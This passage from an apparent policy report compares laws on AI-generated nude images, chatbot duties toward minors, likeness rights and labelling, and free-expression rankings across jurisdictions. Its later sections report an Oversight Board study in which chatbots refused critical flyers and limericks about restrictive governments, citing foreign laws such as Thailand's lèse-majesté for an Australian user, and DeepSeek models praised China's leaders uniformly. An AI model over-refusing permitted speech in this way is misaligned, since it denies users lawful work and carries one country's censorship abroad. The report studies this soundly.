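| Asking for a fake image of an adult | Not covered | Crime since 6 February 2026 | Not covered |
| Making the image | Not covered | Crime since 6 February 2026 | Banned for businesses and organisations since 2 December 2026 |
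| Publishing it | Crime since 19 May 2025 | Crime since 31 January 2024 | Not covered |
| Supplying a tool to make it | Not covered | Crime under a 2026 Act | Banned since 2 December 2026 |
| Leaving it online after a complaint | Unlawful for platforms since 19 May 2026 | Covered by the Online Safety Act | Covered by a different EU law |

The American law concentrates on publication. It makes "knowingly publishing" nonconsensual intimate images a crime, whether they are real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Platforms must also remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026 and can seek $53,088 for each violation.

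This duty applies more clearly to X than to a private chatbot. According to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a covered platform is one that "primarily provides" a forum for material from users. A chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who requested it probably isn't one. The duty becomes relevant when that person posts the picture, and the victim then has to find it and complain.

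In Britain, it is a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent and a separate crime to request one, even if nobody makes it, according to the law firm Richard Nelson LLP. A man who asks a chatbot to undress his colleague may therefore commit an offence even if the chatbot refuses. Parliament passed these offences in 2025, but the government didn't bring them into force immediately. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* attributes the eventual timing to the Grok scandal.

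The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make or supply tools for generating purported intimate images. It received royal assent on 29 April, and Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date it takes effect. In October, the Home Office issued guidance to police on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). In a letter to a fellow peer, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained that the test is whether a reasonable person would consider that someone made or supplied the tool to generate such images. A nudification app plainly meets this test, but a general-purpose chatbot with weak filters probably doesn't, since most people use it for something else.

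The regulator's powers have a gap too. Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. But the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, covers a chatbot only if it has certain features, such as searching the internet or letting users share content. DCMS acknowledges in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that a standalone chatbot without them falls outside the Act even if it poses a similar risk. On 8 December 2026 the ministry opened a seven-week consultation on closing the gap, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027.

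### The EU's ban on nudification

The EU has added a nudification ban to its AI Act, and it applies to some general-purpose chatbots as well as to specialised apps. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks either ban in one of two situations:

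1. The system is intended to produce such material.
2. The system produces it as a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The regulation's list of possible safeguards includes cleaning training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering prompts and answers, detecting abuse and responding to reports. Providers already use most of these to enforce their policies. In the EU, leaving them out can now be illegal if a chatbot predictably generates fake nude images of real people as a result.

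The ban also applies to downloadable models, although regulators should consider how the developer released the model when deciding which corrections are reasonable. A company that drops its list of prohibited uses, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, must therefore still build safeguards into a model it releases in Europe.

Companies and other organisations may not deliberately use a system to make such material, but they don't break the ban if it appears by accident. This part of the AI Act doesn't cover people acting in a purely personal capacity. A man who used AI to make a fake nude from a colleague's photo out of spite would instead be subject to national criminal law.

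The definition of an intimate image covers only exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts. Most of the bikini pictures that made Grok notorious would therefore probably be lawful under this ban, although xAI's own policy now forbids them. British law is somewhat broader because it also counts people covered only by underwear, though it is less clear about swimwear.

The EU's narrow definition allows legitimate uses. A swimwear company can show a model in a different bikini, and a cartoonist can draw a naked president, because cartoonish bodies don't count as realistic. The ban also allows edits that don't make an existing picture more revealing, such as changing the background.

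The regulation could reduce the legal risk of testing models for child sexual abuse material. It exempts anyone with a defence under national law, and its preamble mentions testers who check whether a system complies with the ban. But it doesn't create that defence, so testers in countries without one face the same legal risk as before.

Early enforcement was slow. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon the ban began. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have closed. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU.

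One afternoon is too soon to judge the ban. Green members of the European Parliament, who want tougher enforcement, also commissioned the research. But these sites were the easiest cases to identify, since they exist to undress people. The maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover may not deter an anonymous operator outside Europe. The European Commission has therefore also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools, whose operators need app stores, search results and advertising to reach customers.

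### Minors as users

Laws on minors usually regulate what a service does for young users instead of listing banned words or pictures.

| Place | Rule and starting date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | Companion-chatbot law, 1 January 2026 | Remind known minors to take breaks, and limit sexual content for them |
| New York | AI companion law, 5 November 2025 | Tell all users that they are not talking to a human, and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
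| Australia | Industry codes, 9 March 2026 | Keep sexual and self-harm material from under-18s, with age checks |
| China | Interim measures, 15 August 2023 | Prevent minors from becoming over-reliant or addicted |

California's law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, but not those that only handle customer service. Every operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures for the minor or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

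The limits in SB 243 are weaker than the rules some companies set for themselves. OpenAI tells ChatGPT not to use romantic language with teenagers, but SB 243 doesn't mention romance. Meta's leaked rules allowed a chatbot to admire a child's body, which might not have broken the law.

The word "knows" also gives operators an incentive not to estimate ages, since an operator that doesn't try has fewer users it knows to be minors. It can hardly claim ignorance, though, if a user has said she is 13, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did. Australia's codes largely avoid this problem by requiring age checks for services that could expose children to sexual or self-harm material, although adults then have to prove their age too. A company that breaks the codes can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

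In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably cause harm, such as by encouraging self-harm. He argued that the bill could amount to a total ban. The same month, U.S. senators introduced the GUARD Act, which proposed banning AI companions for minors nationwide and requiring age checks.

New York requires reminders for adults too, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. A repeated notice might have helped Thongbue Wongbandue more than the one that scrolled off his screen, though New York's law would not have covered him because he lived in New Jersey.

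China's 2023 measures don't specify how to prevent addiction, but a draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 proposed a special mode for minors, a guardian's consent before a chatbot offers them emotional companionship, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

### Likeness and labels

Laws on impersonation take the same two approaches as the providers' clauses. Some require the consent of the person imitated, and others require that the audience know the imitation is artificial.

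Consent is the main test in several American states. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and picture. It can also make a company liable for supplying a tool whose main purpose is to imitate people without permission. Since January 2025, California has let the heirs of certain dead people seek at least $10,000 from anyone who uses a digital replica of the dead person in a film or recording without permission. The protection lasts 70 years after death.

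California's law might not have helped Drew Crecente when someone made a Character.AI chatbot of his murdered daughter. The law covers people whose identity had commercial value when they died or because of their death, which is easier to show for an actor than for a teenager. It also applies to films and recordings, not text conversations.

Some proposed laws would give everyone similar protection. The version of the NO FAKES Act introduced in Congress in April 2025 proposed a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. In July 2025, Denmark's government published a draft law that would let people object to realistic imitations of their body, face or voice, with protection lasting until 50 years after their death. The draft included an exception for satire and a planned start date of 31 March 2026. A right like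 Denmark's would better suit private individuals such as Jennifer Crecente because it doesn't depend on fame.

The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. Businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter requirements for evident satire and fiction. Generated text, pictures, sound and video must also carry a mark that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), systems released from 2 August 2026 had to comply with the marking rule immediately, while older ones had until 2 December.

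A machine-readable mark helps a social network detect a fake automatically, but a person looking at a screenshot may not see it. A properly marked chatbot that flirts while posing as an actor could satisfy the EU's disclosure rules and still break a law that requires consent.

### How six jurisdictions rank

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) ranked six jurisdictions by how well their rules on generative AI protect free expression, using international human-rights law as the benchmark. They chose the jurisdictions for their importance in AI and their variety in geography, population and political freedom. Working with experts on each one, they examined laws on political speech, hate, defamation, explicit content and copyright, as well as policies that support expression, such as teaching people how to use AI.

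| Rank | Jurisdiction | Score | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 93.8% | Strong constitutional protection, but a growing patchwork of state laws |
| 2 | European Union | 91.3% | Strong rights in principle, but broad hate-speech rules and vague duties on systemic risk |
| 3 | Brazil | 85.8% | Strong constitutional protection, but a trend towards intervention |
| 4 | South Korea | 70.0% | Strict defamation law and limits on election deepfakes |
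| 5 | India | 58.5% | Wide official discretion over what counts as harmful |
| 6 | China | 12.0% | Models must conform to "socialist core values" |

The 2.5-point gap between the United States and the EU seems small, given that the railway-station pamphlet is protected speech in the United States and probably a crime in the EU's largest country. The scores combine many areas of law, so a large difference on hate speech can have little effect on the overall gap. A single EU score also can't show differences between member countries.

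The ranking measures how free people are to speak, so a country could score highly even if its law does little to protect a woman whose neighbour has made a fake nude from her photo. It dates from October 2025, before Britain, which it doesn't include, made it a crime to request such images and before the EU banned the tools that make them.

The American federal government may also put pressure on chatbots' political answers. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, describes a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. Calvert considers the FTC's concern speculative and thinks the Oversight Board has found a more serious problem.

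### Do chatbots carry one country's limits abroad?

In the Oversight Board's test, models were more than twice as likely to refuse requests for a critical flyer or limerick about a restrictive place as about a permissive one. Restrictive places were those that enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, also rated all five of them "not free".

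For each place, the requests covered a public office, a named leader, an institution and the government as a whole. The Board used software to sort the answers into refusals and compliance, and the software's labels matched those of human reviewers 97 percent of the time. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The plausible range is 2.8 to 27 times, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

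Some answers cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against Thailand's king on the grounds that it could not criticise him or violate "lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to a monarch. The request came from Australia, where no such law applies.

The flyer requests have a weakness as evidence of exported censorship, however. Each began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, and none indicated that the user was in Australia. A model could reasonably have inferred that someone in Bangkok was about to hand out the flyer and risk prison. The Board's example differs because the demonstrators who want a flyer about China are in Brisbane. The limerick requests are better evidence because they didn't mention a protest, but models also refused them less often.

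When the Board asked models for opinions, they refused 41 percent of the requests for both groups of places. When they did answer, they more often told users to support permissive governments, but they were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries. Among answers stating that there was no good reason to protest, 57 percent of the 232 about restrictive governments mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of the 145 about permissive ones. Many of the answers about restrictive governments therefore seem to express concern for the user's safety rather than approval of the regime.

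DeepSeek's models were an exception. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84 percent of DeepSeek-R1's 56 answers. Only 2 percent of R1's answers about Turkey were favourable, so it didn't treat every government this way. Chinese law and political pressure are likely explanations, but the Board tested only the models' outputs and couldn't establish the cause.

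A model's answers can also reflect a government's views because of its training data, without any company intending it. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but they expect some to try.

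The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* argues that restrictive laws in one place are linked to harm to people's rights "no matter where they live". The test supports a link but doesn't show that the laws caused the refusals. A cautious company might train its model to avoid risky protests anywhere, and protests are riskiest in countries that punish dissent.

### One rule for everyone or many local rules?

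A worldwide rule is easier to understand and enforce than rules that vary by country. The company can train one model and test it once, and users don't gain or lose permissions when they cross a border. A worldwide rule also protects people in countries with weak laws. But if the company follows the strictest law on every subject, a Thai law against insulting the king could stop an Australian from writing a limerick about him. Following its home country's law avoids this but makes American or Chinese choices the standard for everyone else.

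Applying rules country by country respects the decisions of different legislatures and can keep a bad law from affecting users in other countries. The Oversight Board points out that social networks already hide some posts only in countries where they are illegal, which it regards as less restrictive than removing them everywhere. It also wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer, to name the country and the restriction, and to publish how they respond to government demands.

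A company can turn a filter on or off by country, but what a model learns in training applies everywhere the model is used, including in products that other companies build on it. A provider that wants to obey Thai law only in Thailand should therefore use a local filter and keep the restriction out of training. Even then, the provider has to determine where each user is, and people can disguise their location.

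A local filter also involves the company in censorship, because the company is helping to enforce a law that violates human rights. Under UN principles, companies facing such conflicts should look for ways to respect human rights. A company could leave the country, but its users there would then lose the chatbot for everything else, including medical questions and homework. Staying and stating clearly which answers the law has blocked seems better in most cases, as long as the company doesn't also have to report its users to the police.

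Whether a provider applies a rule by country or worldwide should depend on whom the rule protects. Laws on minors protect the user, so it is sensible to apply them by the user's location. A provider can apply Australia's age checks in Australia without affecting teenagers in Brazil. Rules on intimate images protect someone else, who may live in another country, so a worldwide ban is better. Few people have a good reason to generate a nude image of a stranger, so the ban would block little legitimate use.

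A single worldwide rule is harder to set for impersonation. Banning deceptive imitation everywhere would burden almost nobody, but requiring people's consent for every use of their likeness would extend the strictest country's limits on political satire to all users. A provider could require consent in all countries for advertising and companion characters, and follow local law on commentary.

The case for applying a country's speech restrictions only within that country is strongest for opinions about governments, because a law against criticising a king protects him and harms everyone else. Hate speech is more difficult, because a hateful pamphlet about Muslim immigrants harms people wherever someone hands it out. A company can reasonably refuse to write one anywhere as a matter of its own policy, but it should state that the rule is its own so that a user in Texas doesn't mistake it for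 the law.
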